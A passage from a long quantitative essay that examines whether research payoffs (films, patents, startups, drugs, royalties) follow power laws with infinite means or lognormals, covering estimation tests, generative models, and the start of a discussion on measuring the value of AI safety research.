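Adding failures can still change an estimate if researchers define the tail as a fixed share of the sample. The top quarter of 270 projects, or 67 projects, would include about two-thirds of the marketed drugs. Because the plot for drugs bends, the fitted slope would fall from 1.22 towards the 0.43 that Scherer and colleagues found for all the drugs of the 1970s. Researchers can avoid this by setting the cut-off as an amount of money.

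Grabowski and Vernon instead included the cost of failures in the average research cost of each marketed drug, which lowers the average profit from $83.5 million to $2.5 million. Subtracting the same amount from every drug's payoff hardly affects the largest payoffs, so it does not change the tail exponent either.

### Films as a substitute for research

In *Economic returns of research*, Sornette and Zajdenweber (1998) wanted to know how unequal research returns are, but found that most companies do not keep suitable records. They used films instead, which they conceded might seem shocking. They argued that success in both fields takes talent, hard work, patience, investment, technology and luck, and that film studios, like research managers, have to approve budgets before they know what a project will earn.

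Their main sample was the 100 films with the highest worldwide cinema revenue in 1993. *Jurassic Park* made $868 million, *The Fugitive* $349 million, and the hundredth film about $23 million. The estimated exponent was 1.3, with a stated error of 0.1. Gabaix and Ibragimov's formula gives a standard error of 0.18 and a range of 0.95 to 1.65, so this sample alone does not quite rule out an exponent of one.

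Sornette and Zajdenweber also looked at roughly the 20 most successful films of each year from 1977 to 1994 and found exponents of about 1.5 ± 0.3. One year's estimate is imprecise, since the error for 20 films is about 25%. But if the 18 years are independent, the average exponent has a standard error of only about 0.09, so it is clearly above one, and the mean revenue of films appears to be finite.

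Expensive films tend to earn more, so high revenue does not always mean a high return. For the 20 films of 1993 with the highest revenue relative to their budget, the exponent was about 1.55. With so few films, even the more precise Hill formula gives a range of about 0.9 to 2.2. The revenue figures leave out video rentals, which brought in about as much as cinemas did.

Sornette and Zajdenweber used the exponent of 1.3 to simulate a country that spends 1% of its income on research every year. The return on each dollar follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 50 cents. The average return is about two dollars, but in 59% of years research returns less than it costs. Most of the growth comes from a few lucky years, so even several decades of data might not show whether research pays.

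This lesson would apply to any payoffs with a similarly heavy tail, but films are poor evidence that research payoffs have an exponent of 1.3. Cinema tickets cost about the same for every film, most of the revenue arrives within a year, and the distributor collects it. A discovery can stay useful for decades and benefit people who never pay for it. Sornette and Zajdenweber suggest that the exponent for research may be lower, because discoveries such as electricity and antibiotics changed the whole economy.

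The exponent also depends on which films are included. In the same paper, the exponent for gold records per singer was 1, but it was 2.7 among the 100 most successful performers. A match between two exponents also doesn't show that the same process produced both. *Sales Distribution of Consumer Electronics* (2010) found an exponent of 1.3 for digital cameras, the same as for films. *A simple view of the heavy-tailed sales distributions* (2014) derives the exponent for films from weekly changes in their takings. These changes depend on audiences and have no clear counterpart in research.

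University royalties now provide more direct evidence on the returns from research, because they come from actual discoveries. The six universities' slopes of 0.61 to 0.65 are probably too low, but they are a better starting point for estimating those returns than film grosses are.

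## Power law or lognormal: does the average really fail to exist?

The fitted exponents for university royalties, patent values and some startup returns are below one, but they imply an infinite mean only if the power law continues beyond the largest observation. If the plot bends downward instead, as a lognormal's does, the exponent describes only the fitted range. Patent economists have disagreed since the late 1990s about which distribution the tail follows. Most samples cannot distinguish the two, because the curves nearly coincide over the range sampled.

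### How a lognormal imitates an exponent below one

A lognormal gets steeper as payoffs rise, so we have to measure its slope at one payoff at a time. The local slope at a payoff x is the exponent that we would estimate from payoffs close to x:

local slope = φ(z) / (σ × [1 − Φ(z)]), where z = (ln x − μ)/σ

Here z is how many standard deviations ln x is above the mean log payoff, φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the fraction of payoffs larger than x.

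A lognormal whose mean is ten times its median roughly matches Gambardella and colleagues' estimates for European patents, a mean of over 3 million euros and a median of about 300,000. The ratio of mean to median is e^(σ²/2), so σ is √(2 ln 10), or 2.15. At the level that a quarter of patents exceed, z is 0.67 and φ(z) is 0.318, so the local slope is 0.318 / (0.25 × 2.15), or 0.59. The table repeats the calculation for higher levels. Its last column shows where a power law would put the same levels if we fitted it to the top tenth with the Hill estimator, which gives an exponent of 0.98.

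| Share of patents above the level | Level, lognormal | Local slope | Level, power law fitted to the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 4 | €1.3 million | 0.59 | – |
| One in 10 | €4.7 million | 0.82 | €4.7 million |
| One in 100 | €44 million | 1.24 | €49 million |
| One in 1,000 | €230 million | 1.57 | €505 million |
| One in a million | €8.1 billion | 2.31 | €560 billion |

The local slope stays below one until only about 4% of patents remain. Far out in the tail, it rises by about 0.5 for every tenfold increase in value, so no single exponent describes the whole tail. Hill estimates are higher than the local slope at the cut-off because they average over the steeper part above it, but the estimate for the top quarter would still be below one, at 0.78. A power law fitted to the top quarter or the top tenth of these patents would therefore imply that their mean is infinite, when it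 is 3 million euros.

The mean is finite because, at high enough values, the number of patents falls faster than their value rises. If we again sort payoffs into bands that double in size, each successive band adds more to the mean up to about 30 million euros, a hundred times the median, and less after that. The 1.6% of patents worth more than 30 million euros account for half of the total value.

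A finite mean can still be very hard to measure. The standard deviation of this lognormal is ten times its mean, so the average of 772 patents, the size of the German sample, would have a standard error of 36% of the mean. About a fifth of the mean comes from values that fewer than one patent in 772 reaches. The average of a sample this size would therefore usually be too low and would tend to rise as the sample grew, much as it would if the mean were infinite.

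The last two rows of the table show why the choice of curve matters. The two curves differ by only about 10% down to the top hundredth, but by a factor of 70 at one in a million. Clauset and colleagues warn that forecasts of rare, large events "can differ enormously" between curves that are indistinguishable in the available data.

### Random growth with a known mean

Scherer and colleagues ran a simulation in which the true mean is known and finite, and it still produced a slope of one. They started 100 imaginary companies at $1,000 each and changed each company's value by a random percentage every month for 120 months. Growth averaged 1.03% a month with a standard deviation of 18.6%, which was the average volatility they had measured for 53 real technology companies after their initial public offerings.

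The logarithm of each company's final value is the sum of 120 independent monthly changes, so it is close to normally distributed and the value is close to lognormal. The standard deviation of the logarithm grows with the square root of time, from about 0.19 after one month to about 2.1 after 120 months. The 120-month figure is almost the same as in the patent example.

The table's last column shows what a rank-size regression would give if the 25 largest of 100 values each had exactly the size typical for its rank in a lognormal sample.

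| Months | Share of the top ten companies | Slope, all 100 | Slope, top 25 | Slope expected for the top 25 of a lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31% | 0.93 | 2.29 | 1.87 |
| 48 | 49% | 0.63 | 1.23 | 1.32 |
| 72 | 58% | 0.51 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| 96 | 62% | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| 120 | 67% | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

With 25 observations, a slope of 1.00 has a standard error of about 0.28, so the simulated slopes match the expected ones about as closely as a sample this small allows. The expected slope falls below one after about seven years, but the mean still exists. At 120 months it is $1,000 × 1.0103^120, or about $3,400. The median is about $400, so the typical company lost more than half its value. The best one reached $76,848.

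The real companies had a similar slope overall, 0.47 at the end of 1995. Their slope for the top quarter was lower than in the simulation, 0.72 compared with 1.00, but the top quarter contained only 13 companies, so chance could easily explain the gap. Differences in volatility could also have contributed, because the most volatile companies have the best chance of reaching the top, and monthly standard deviations among the real companies ranged from 10% to 31%.

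Scherer and colleagues then checked whether the logarithms of the real values followed a normal distribution, which has a skewness (how lopsided it is) of 0 and a kurtosis (how much weight lies in the extremes) of 3. The logarithms for the real companies had a skewness of −0.03 and a kurtosis of 3.09 in 1995, and those for the simulated companies had −0.22 and 2.91. These results are good evidence against a power law that covers all the companies, because the logarithms would then have a skewness of 2 and a kurtosis of 9. But a power law that began only among the top five or six companies would hardly change either figure, so the results are weak evidence about the top few.

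The simulation shows that after a decade, ordinary random growth with a finite mean produces a slope of about one in the top quarter of 100 observations, but it does not establish that real payoffs are lognormal.

### The dispute over patents

Harhoff and colleagues compared three distributions with the German and US-origin patent values, by eye and by maximum likelihood. They tried a Pareto, which has one parameter once the cut-off is fixed, a two-parameter lognormal, and a three-parameter Singh-Maddala distribution, for which P(X > x) = [1 + (x/b)^a]^(−q). The Singh-Maddala curve bends at small x and becomes a power law at large x, with a tail exponent of a times q. The lognormal fitted best.

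The lognormal was almost certain to fit better than the Pareto distribution, because Harhoff and colleagues used a low cut-off that took in nearly the whole sample. A Pareto distribution is a straight line on a log-log plot, and the plot of these data bends. The comparison with the Singh-Maddala distribution is more informative, because that curve allows for both a bent body and a power-law tail. Even so, maximum likelihood gives every patent equal weight, whatever its value. In a sample of 772, the top 1% is eight patents, which probably hold more than half the value. A curve that describes the other 764 slightly better will rank higher even if it is badly wrong about those eight.

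Similar evidence comes from patent renewals. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* reports that the economist Mark Schankerman fitted several distributions to data on nearly all French patent applications from 1969 to 1982. The lognormal fitted best in all four fields he studied: pharmaceuticals, chemicals, mechanical engineering and electronics. But renewal data are informative mainly about the body of the distribution.

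Silverberg and Verspagen accepted that the distributions as a whole look lognormal but argued that the tails are heavy. According to Sanditov's summary, they replied to Harhoff and colleagues that a Pareto distribution fits the tail better when the cut-off is set correctly.

This reply has three problems. The first is that a heavy tail, as Silverberg and Verspagen define it, is no evidence of an infinite mean. They call a tail heavy if large values become rare more slowly than under an exponential distribution. The lecture notes *Heavy-Tailed Distributions* point out that a lognormal, which has a finite mean, also meets that definition.

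Another is that the Hill estimator assumes a power law and cannot test for one. A lognormal with σ of 2.4, and so a mean about 18 times the median, would give an estimate of 0.7 for the top quarter, the same as their exponent for money values. As the cut-off rises, the estimate should level off if the tail is a power law but keep rising if it is lognormal. Silverberg and Verspagen tried several definitions of the tail for the Dutch and British surveys, but samples of a few hundred patents are too small to show much. In the patent example with σ at 2.15, the Hill estimate should rise from 0.78 for the top quarter to 1.38 for the top hundredth. With 772 patents, though, the second estimate would rest on eight values and have a standard error of about 0.5.

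The remaining difficulty is choosing the cut-off. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so raising the cut-off makes a power law look better whether or not it is correct. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018), which compares the two curves for natural events, finds that searching for the cut-off at which a lognormal turns into a power law can give erratic results. It also notes that a lognormal may be preferable when it fits a much larger range, even if a power law fits the top equally well.

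Both sides may therefore be right about what they measured. Harhoff and colleagues have good evidence that the values of most patents follow a lognormal distribution. Silverberg and Verspagen have reasonable evidence of an exponent below one somewhere in the upper part of the range. Neither result establishes how values are distributed among the few most valuable patents, which determine whether a mean exists.

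### What the startup data exclude

Othman rejected the lognormal for AngelList investments because it could not account for the largest multiples. About 1% of the investments that gained value returned at least 22 times their cost.

This is evidence against one particular lognormal, which Othman fitted to the whole range of gains. Small gains are far more common than large ones, so the fit depends mainly on them. A fair comparison would fit the power law and the lognormal to the same investments above the same cut-off. Othman estimated the exponent with software based on the methods of Clauset and colleagues, but the post doesn't give the results of either of their two tests.

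The sample also mixes investments of different ages, and a mixture of lognormals has a fatter tail than a single lognormal. Suppose half the investments are recent and half are older, with a median multiple of one in both groups, and the logarithm of the multiple has a standard deviation of 0.9 for the recent investments and 1.8 for the older ones. A single lognormal with the same overall spread would underestimate the frequency of hundredfold returns by a factor of about four and thousandfold returns by a factor of about fifty. We would be right to reject the single lognormal, even though the mixture has a finite mean.

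For his second argument, Othman drew random portfolios of ten investments from the real data and compared each with the average of all 1,808 investments. The average beat 66% of the portfolios. When he replaced the winning returns with draws from the fitted power law, the average beat 73% (the median of five simulations). He concludes that a power law can explain why small portfolios usually fall short of the average. But any distribution in which a few winners earn most of the money, including a wide lognormal, can also explain it.

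The larger Correlation Ventures sample of over 21,000 investments allows a fairer comparison. Two points determine either curve, so we can draw each through the shares of investments that returned more than 1 and more than 50 times their cost, then check how well it predicts the shares at multiples in between.

| Return multiple | Share above it, data | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
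| 5 | 9.9% | 9.4% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The lognormal fits much better, though not perfectly. It has a σ of 1.73 and an average multiple of about 2.3, which is plausible for venture investments. The tail could still follow a power law above a multiple of about 10, but the exponent between 10 and 50 is 1.43, so a power law that continued at that rate would also have a finite mean. For these investments, at least, the average exists under either curve. An infinite mean would require the tail to become heavier above a multiple of 50, or investors to hold their shares for much longer.

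### Testing one curve against the other

The standard procedure for comparing the curves comes from Clauset and colleagues. After choosing the cut-off and estimating the exponent, they run two tests.

1. The goodness-of-fit test asks whether a power law is plausible at all. They measure the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted power law. They then generate about 2,500 artificial samples from the fitted power law, fit a new power law to each and measure the same gap. If no more than a tenth of the artificial samples have a larger gap than the real data, they reject the power law.
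2. The likelihood-ratio test asks which of two curves fits better. They calculate how probable the data are under each curve, take the logarithm of the ratio, and divide it by its standard deviation. A result far from zero favours one curve. A result close to zero means that the data cannot decide.

When Clauset and colleagues classified artificial samples by the sign of the log-likelihood ratio alone, they misclassified uncomfortably many at moderate sample sizes. Errors fell to a few per thousand when they allowed for undecided cases.

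They applied the procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws, from earthquakes to book sales. A power law was plausible for 17 of them but convincing for only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. They could rule out the lognormal only for the sizes of files downloaded from the web, and the power law fitted those badly too. They concluded that the two curves are generally "extremely difficult" to tell apart without a very large sample.

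Neither test focuses on the largest payoffs, which matter most for the mean. Clauset and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of the gap between the data and the fitted curve is relatively insensitive at the extremes, because both cumulative curves approach the same limit there. The likelihood ratio can favour one curve even when both fit poorly, so they run the goodness-of-fit test first.

The comparison is also lopsided, because data can reject a power law in favour of a lognormal but can never reject every lognormal in favour of a power law. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* explains that a power law is a limiting case of a lognormal that has been cut off from below. If σ grows while μ is kept equal to −ασ², the lognormal's curve on the logarithmic plot straightens, and in the limit it becomes a power law with tail exponent α. The strongest evidence for a power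 law is therefore a failure to find a bend in the curve, and the strength of that evidence depends on the sample size.

### How much data would be enough

*Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* describes a simple test that is the most powerful of its kind for telling a power law from a lognormal. We divide each payoff above the cut-off by the cut-off, take the logarithms, and divide their standard deviation by their mean. For a power law the result should be 1, with a standard error of about 1/√n for n payoffs. For a lognormal it should be lower, by an amount that depends on how far up the distribution the cut-off lies but not on σ, so a very unequal lognormal is no harder to detect than a mildly unequal one.

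From this we can estimate how many observations would give a 50% chance of rejecting a power law at the 5% significance level when the payoffs are really lognormal.

| Where the tail begins | Expected result for a lognormal | Payoffs needed in the tail | Payoffs needed in the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 0.82 | 90 | 350 |
| Top tenth | 0.87 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Top hundredth | 0.92 | 410 | 41,000 |

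The experiments with artificial data agree fairly well. Clauset and colleagues drew samples from a lognormal with a σ of 2, restricted to values above 15, which is roughly its top ninth. With 100 values or fewer, they could not reject a power law. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* repeats the experiment with values grouped into classes, as in the patent surveys. Rejecting the power law then required about 300 values, and coarser classes required larger samples.

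By this standard, the samples behind the published exponents are large enough to detect a bend across the top quarter or top half, and Scherer and colleagues found bends there. Most are too small to detect one in the top tenth. The German tail of 81 patents has about half the observations it would need, and the tails for drugs and for the companies that went public have far too few, with 13 to 23 each. The survey of 9,550 European patents could show whether there is a bend in the top tenth if its classes are fine enough. Even the 21,000 startup investments are too few for the top hundredth, which contains about 210 of them, because an even chance of detecting a bend would take 410.

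More data would help less than we might hope. Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette's *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns* compared the power law with a stretched exponential, using 28,415 daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1896 to 2000 and a year of five-minute returns of the Nasdaq index. Under a stretched exponential, the chance of exceeding x falls as e^(−(x/s)^c), with c below one. All its moments are finite, like the lognormal's, but with a small enough c it can match a power law arbitrarily closely over any limited range.

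Beyond the most extreme 5% of returns, the two curves described the data equally well. Yet in three of the four tails, the fitted exponent was still rising at the highest usable cut-offs. The researchers suspected the true tail was thinner than any power law, but said they could not determine its exact form.

Malevergne and colleagues suggest that, for most practical purposes, describing the observed data well matters more than knowing the tail's ultimate shape. This is sensible advice for a risk manager if the worst plausible day is similar to days already on record. It is less useful for patents or research projects, where payoffs larger than any in the sample may contribute much of the average.

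Current evidence favors a finite mean for startup returns over ordinary holding periods. The largest sample curves as a lognormal would, and its exponent is above one at the highest multiples. The question is still open for patent values and university royalties. A lognormal can easily explain most of the exponents below one, but the 0.43 for US-origin patents would require one so wide that its mean is roughly two thousand times its median.

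When the tests are inconclusive, Clauset and colleagues recommend asking what process could have generated the data and whether that process would produce a power law or a lognormal.

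## Processes that produce heavy tails

Several processes can produce heavy tails, and the exponent depends on different features of a field in each one. An exponent estimated for startups or patents therefore applies to other work, such as AI safety research, only if a similar process produces the payoffs there. Economists have studied four main candidates: growth that stops at a random time, races for markets of unequal size, success that attracts further use, and the search for the best idea.

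### Growth that stops at a random time

Suppose a new product's profits grow at a constant rate g until a better product displaces it, and that displacement happens at a constant rate d, regardless of the product's age. *A Schumpeterian Model of Top Income Inequality* (Jones and Kim, 2014) uses this process to explain why the highest incomes follow a Pareto distribution.

1. The chance that a product lasts longer than t years is e^(−dt).
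2. A product that starts at size m reaches m·e^(gt) after t years. It therefore exceeds x only if it lasts longer than ln(x/m)/g years.
3. Putting that time into the first formula gives P(X > x) = (m/x)^(d/g).

The tail exponent is d/g, where d is the stopping rate and g is the growth rate, so the mean is infinite whenever g is at least as large as d. *Geometrically stopped Markovian random growth processes and Pareto tails* (Beare and Toda, 2017) traces the result to a 1957 paper by Wold and Whittle, which misprints the fraction as g/d.

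If products grow at 30% a year, compounded continuously, and stop growing at a rate of 20% a year, they grow for five years on average and the exponent is 0.67. After 10 years, 13.5% of products are still growing, and each is 20 times its original size. After 20 years, 1.8% are still growing, at 403 times their original size. Between those two dates, the combined size of the products still growing rises from 2.7 to 7.4 times the starting size of all products. It keeps rising, so there is no finite mean. Swapping the two rates gives an exponent of 1.5 and a mean of three times the starting size. When the two rates are close, a small difference in either can determine whether the mean is finite. With a stopping rate of 30%, growth of 28% gives an exponent of 1.07 and a finite mean, while growth of 32% gives an exponent of 0.94 and no finite mean.

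A time limit, such as patent expiry, caps the payoffs. If growth at 30% must end within 20 years, no product can exceed 403 times its starting size, and the mean is about 20 times. With a 40-year limit, the cap is about 163,000 times the starting size and the mean is about 162 times.

Real growth is uneven. If sizes also fluctuate at random with volatility σ, the exponent is the positive solution of an equation that Beare and Toda take from a 2001 paper by Reed:

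(σ²/2)α² + (g − σ²/2)α − d = 0

Here g is the average growth rate. Setting α to one leaves g − d = 0, so volatility doesn't change the threshold for an infinite mean. Volatility does move the exponent closer to one, whether it starts above or below. When σ is 50%, the 0.67 above becomes 0.75 and the 1.5 becomes 1.28. This may be one reason so many estimates are close to one.

The power law depends on the random stopping time. If we measured every product at the same age, random growth would give a lognormal distribution, as in the simulation by Scherer and colleagues. *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19 Cases* (2020), which applies the idea to outbreaks in different counties, shows that the distribution of times need not be exponential throughout, provided its upper tail is exponential. But its argument requires the time to be independent of growth.

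Startups probably violate that condition, because successful ones tend to go public or find a buyer sooner than others. Cochrane's corrected figures imply average growth of about 55% a year, with a volatility of 89%. If investors sold at random times, after four years on average, the exponent would be 0.63. If the most valuable startups instead went public or found a buyer at a rate of 100% a year, or after about a year on average, the exponent far out in the tail would be 1.41. That exponent therefore depends on how quickly growth ends for the biggest successes, which may be very different from how quickly it ends for a typical startup.

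The blog post *On Power Laws* applies a step-by-step version of this process to venture funding. If a startup gets through each round with probability s, and its value is then multiplied by k, the exponent is ln(1/s)/ln k. Doubling with a chance of one half gives an exponent of one, as in the St. Petersburg lottery, and so does tripling with a chance of one third. About 33% of startups get from seed to Series A, and typical valuations roughly triple, which would give an exponent of about one. The later steps don't fit this pattern. For example, about 75% of startups get from Series B to Series C, and typical valuations more than double, which would put the exponent far below one. However, these valuations are for different sets of companies, so they are a poor basis for estimating the exponent.

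The analogy also assumes that startups keep their last valuation when they fail to raise another round, which the post acknowledges is unrealistic. If those startups returned nothing, everyone who invested for a fixed number of rounds would get either zero or the full gain, which is not a power law. The post is also wrong to suggest that growth that can reverse leads to a lognormal at best, because Reed's equation allows for losses and still gives a power law.

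The best test of the process is to measure growth and stopping separately and check whether they predict the right exponent. Jones and Kim tried this with American incomes. They estimated that the fastest-growing top incomes rose by about 24% a year around 1980, 30% around 1989 and 44% in 1995–96. They chose the rate at which fast growth ends so that the model matched the exponent of 3.0 for the first period. The model then predicted exponents of 2.5 and 1.8 for the later periods, compared with actual values of 2.1 and 1.8. This is encouraging, but there were only two predictions, and the last growth rate came from a different data source. Jones and Kim call the exercise suggestive.

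Beare and Toda ran a similar test on the populations of Japanese towns. A model that assumed each period's growth was independent of the last predicted an exponent of 8 to 9 from the measured growth rates, but the actual exponent was about 1.3. The model came close only after they let towns switch between lasting periods of faster and slower growth. Average growth rates can therefore give a badly wrong exponent if a few members of the group grow fast for a long time.

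The basic model can also be checked against the ages of products. If everything grew at the same rate, the oldest products would have the largest payoffs. Jones and Kim note that Google and Microsoft became huge much faster than plausible versions of the basic model allow. They therefore let some newcomers start in a temporary phase of very fast growth. In that version, the end of the fast phase counts as stopping, even if the business survives for decades.

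### Races for markets of unequal size

Growth models usually start every product at the same size. Scherer and colleagues asked whether the opportunities themselves have to be unequal to produce heavy tails. They first tested whether the ordinary risks of research would be enough. They gave 156 imaginary firms the same potential profit and multiplied it by three random probabilities, for technical success, market launch and financial success, with averages taken from Mansfield's study of industrial projects. The top tenth of firms earned only 24% of the profits, and the tail slope was 4.33, much steeper than in any of the real data.

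They then simulated innovation races in more detail. Each race ran as follows.

1. Draw the market's potential annual profit.
2. Draw the number of competing firms and the time each needs to finish its research.
3. Give the first firm to enter the largest market share and later firms smaller ones.
4. Reduce everyone's profits through price competition if the market is less concentrated than one with three equal firms.
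5. Let profits decay once a better product appears from outside.
6. Discount the profits at 10% a year.

Scherer and colleagues ran 20 versions of the simulation, each with 120 races, and recorded the profits of the first firm to enter.

| Market sizes | Number of firms | Obsolescence | Share of the top tenth | Tail slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly even | either version | either version | 23–27% | 2.77–4.23 |
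| Very unequal | unrelated to market size | unrelated to market size | 45–55% | 1.10–1.31 |
| Very unequal | unrelated to market size | sooner and faster in larger markets | 32–45% | 1.37–2.18 |
| Very unequal | higher in larger markets | unrelated to market size | 29–40% | 1.49–2.67 |
| Very unequal | higher in larger markets | sooner and faster in larger markets | 26–30% | 2.19–2.50 |

Only runs with very unequal markets and entry unrelated to market size came near the real data. The closest runs resembled the drugs, whose slopes were 1.22 and 1.36. The startups and patents had slopes below one, but no run produced a slope that low. Scherer and colleagues tried 20 more runs, with changes such as random growth in market shares and stronger advantages for the first firm. In those runs, the lowest slope among first entrants was 1.54.

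Competition thins the tail because it reduces profits most in the largest markets. In the runs where entry depends on market size, an average market attracts about three firms and the largest about 18. Twelve equal firms would compete away 84% of the potential profit and share the remaining 16%. Obsolescence can also thin the tail. When it is unrelated to market size, decay starts in about the eleventh year on average and removes about 14% of the remaining profit each year. When it depends on market size, larger markets attract replacements sooner and lose profits faster, much as if the stopping rate in the growth model rose with size.

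Most of the inequality in these simulations comes from the assumed market sizes. Scherer and colleagues based the unequal markets on American manufacturing industries, where the largest tenth held 45% of the total and the tail slope was 1.41. Every other factor in the model has an upper limit (a firm's market share, for example, cannot exceed 100%), so profits cannot have a heavier tail than markets do. The largest market was about 12 times the average, whereas one German patent was worth over 100 times the average in its survey. The simulations may therefore have produced no slopes below one because of the assumed market sizes, rather than because the model lacks some process. A race of this kind could give an infinite mean only if market sizes had one.

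Scherer and colleagues give two reasons why large markets might attract no more competitors than small ones. Firms often cannot tell in advance how large a market will be. They also have specialised abilities, as Henderson and Cockburn found in research on drug development, so many cannot pursue the best opportunity even if they see it. We could test the idea by counting the firms that began work on each innovation, including those that gave up. If the number rose strongly with the eventual size of the market, this explanation would be much weaker.

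### Success that attracts further use

In Sanditov's model of patent citations, large differences can develop between patents that begin as equals. Each patent is an urn and each citation a ball. The chance that the next ball lands in a given urn is proportional to

v + c^f

where c is the number of citations the patent already has, v is a constant that gives uncited patents a chance, and f is the strength of the feedback. Engineers tend to start from solutions that have worked before, so an invention that others have built on often is more likely to be built on again.

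Sanditov fitted the model to 50,263 American patents from 1989, which had received about 341,000 citations by 1999. With f = 1, a patent with 100 citations is about nine times as likely as one with 10 to get the next citation. This version fitted the patents with few citations (98% had 30 or fewer), but its tail was much too thin. The best fit was f = 1.26, which makes the patent with 100 citations about 16 times as likely to get the next one. For European patents, the best fit was f = 1.3. The tail exponent of citations was between 3 and 4 for both sets of patents.

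Feedback this strong does not produce a stable exponent, because a single patent would eventually collect almost all new citations. The exponents of 3 to 4 therefore describe only the first ten years. Feedback with f equal to one can produce a lasting power law if new patents keep arriving, but Sanditov followed a fixed group. If patents and citations arrive in a steady ratio, the average number of citations per patent is finite, so the exponent of such a power law must be above one.

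The model also fits data-processing patents alone, which supports it. These patents receive more citations than others, but the best-fitting value of f is again 1.26, so the heavy tail does not come merely from mixing fields with different citation practices.

The fit is still weak evidence that success attracts citations. The final distribution could look the same if some patents were better from the start and received more citations every year for that reason. A stronger test would compare patents that had equal numbers of citations after, say, three years, since the model implies that their prospects are identical. If something known when the patents were granted still predicted which of them would later receive more citations, the effect of earlier success could not be the whole explanation.

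Early leaders can stay ahead even if past success has no effect on growth, so their staying ahead is not enough to show feedback. In the random-growth simulation by Scherer and colleagues, which had no feedback, three of the four most valuable companies after 120 months were already among the top 13 after 48. They also checked whether real companies' price trends in the first three years after a public offering continued. Of 19 companies with a rising trend that was significantly related to later prices, the trend continued for six and reversed for 13. Feedback is hard to detect in share prices, though, because investors who expect a company to keep growing will pay for that growth immediately. Scherer and colleagues think that feedback almost certainly helped Microsoft after IBM chose its operating system for personal computers.

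Feedback in citations also does little to explain tail exponents below one for monetary values. Sanditov mentions a 1990 study of CT scanners by Trajtenberg, in which patent counts best tracked the scanners' benefit to society when weighted by citations raised to a power of about 1.3 to 1.5. If the value of individual patents followed the same rule, citation exponents of 3 to 4 would become value exponents of roughly 2 to 3. The conversion is rough because Trajtenberg compared totals over time, not individual patents, but the result is far from the 0.7 that Silverberg and Verspagen estimated for the monetary value of patents.

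### The search for the best idea

Some growth theories assume a power law instead of deriving one. Kortum's *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994) offers an explanation for why the number of American research scientists had risen for decades while productivity grew fairly steadily and the number of patents by American inventors hardly changed. In the model, the quality of each new idea is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and inventors can patent an idea only if it is better than all earlier ideas for the same product. The hundredth idea for a product therefore has a one in a hundred chance of being patentable, so a constant flow of patents requires more and more research.

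For productivity to grow at a steady percentage rate, each patented idea must improve on the previous best by the same percentage on average, however good the previous best already was. Kortum proves that only a Pareto distribution, which keeps the same shape above any level, has this property. The model also implies a simple relation:

productivity growth = growth of the research stock / α

Kortum assumes that the exponent α is above one, which makes the average quality of ideas finite. According to the paper, econometric estimates of 1/α are generally below 0.1, so the exponent is above 10, and the tail is far thinner than those for patent profits. At an exponent of 10, 5% annual growth in the research stock (all the research done so far) raises productivity by only 0.5% a year. Kortum calculates that with parameters like these, industrial research accounts for 10–20% of productivity growth.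 For research to account for all of it, the exponent would have to be a fifth to a tenth as large.

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) calls the Pareto assumption a "chicken and egg" problem because it is unclear whether the power law or economic growth came first. Jones shows that growth does not require a power law if new ideas are combinations of old ones. With a thin-tailed distribution such as the exponential, the best of N ideas improves only in proportion to the logarithm of N. But the number of possible combinations doubles with each added ingredient. Twenty ingredients can make about a million combinations and 40 about a trillion, so doubling the ingredients doubles the logarithm. The best combination therefore improves in proportion to the number of ingredients, and if that number grows by a constant percentage each year, so does the quality of the best idea.

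Steady economic growth is therefore no evidence that ideas have a heavy tail. Patent counts could in principle distinguish the two theories. The total number of record-breaking ideas also rises with the logarithm of N, so the number of new ones each year should grow if researchers try out all the combinations, but stay constant in Kortum's model. The flat patent counts up to about 1990 favour Kortum's model, but only if inventors kept patenting the same share of their record-breaking ideas. Kortum had concluded earlier that this share must have fallen. Measuring successive improvements to the same product would be more informative. If the percentage gains shrank as the product got better, that would count against a Pareto distribution.

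Even if the quality of ideas follows a power law, inventors' profits need not. In Kortum's model, an inventor whose product is Y times as good as the next best can charge Y times what it costs to make, and so keeps a fraction 1 − 1/Y of what buyers spend on it, which is 90% for a tenfold improvement and 99% for a hundredfold one. Because this share can't exceed 100% however large the improvement, the exponent for patent profits can differ greatly from the exponent for what the inventions are worth to everyone else.

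## What the value of safety research is measured in, and whether it has a limit

Nearly all the tail exponents estimated for patents, startups and drugs describe amounts of money. AI safety research, which tries to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, mostly produces results that nobody sells, so we have to decide what to measure. The choice of measure can greatly change the exponent, which for patents is about 0.7 for money values but 3 to 5 for citations. The choice also determines whether payoffs have an upper limit. If they do, their mean must be finite.

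### Four possible measures

Papers and citations are the easiest measures to collect. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 34 AI safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025 at the venues it covered, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers. Counting papers gives each one the same value, so it can't show whether a few matter far more than the rest. Citations do distinguish between papers, but they measure influence on other researchers. Hundreds of researchers can build on a paper without making any AI system safer, and work that a company keeps to itself gets no citations.

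Adoption by AI developers is closer to the goal. For example, in 2023 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy, which sets out how a company will keep the risks of its most advanced models at an acceptable level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes how leading AI companies have since adopted such policies. But a company can adopt a policy without changing its behaviour, and outsiders have trouble checking whether it has changed. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that corporate research concentrates on risks before release, and called for more outside access to data on how AI systems behave in use. Counting adopters can also understate differences in value. If there are only ten leading developers, one result can have at most ten times as many adopters as another, even if it is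 a thousand times as valuable.

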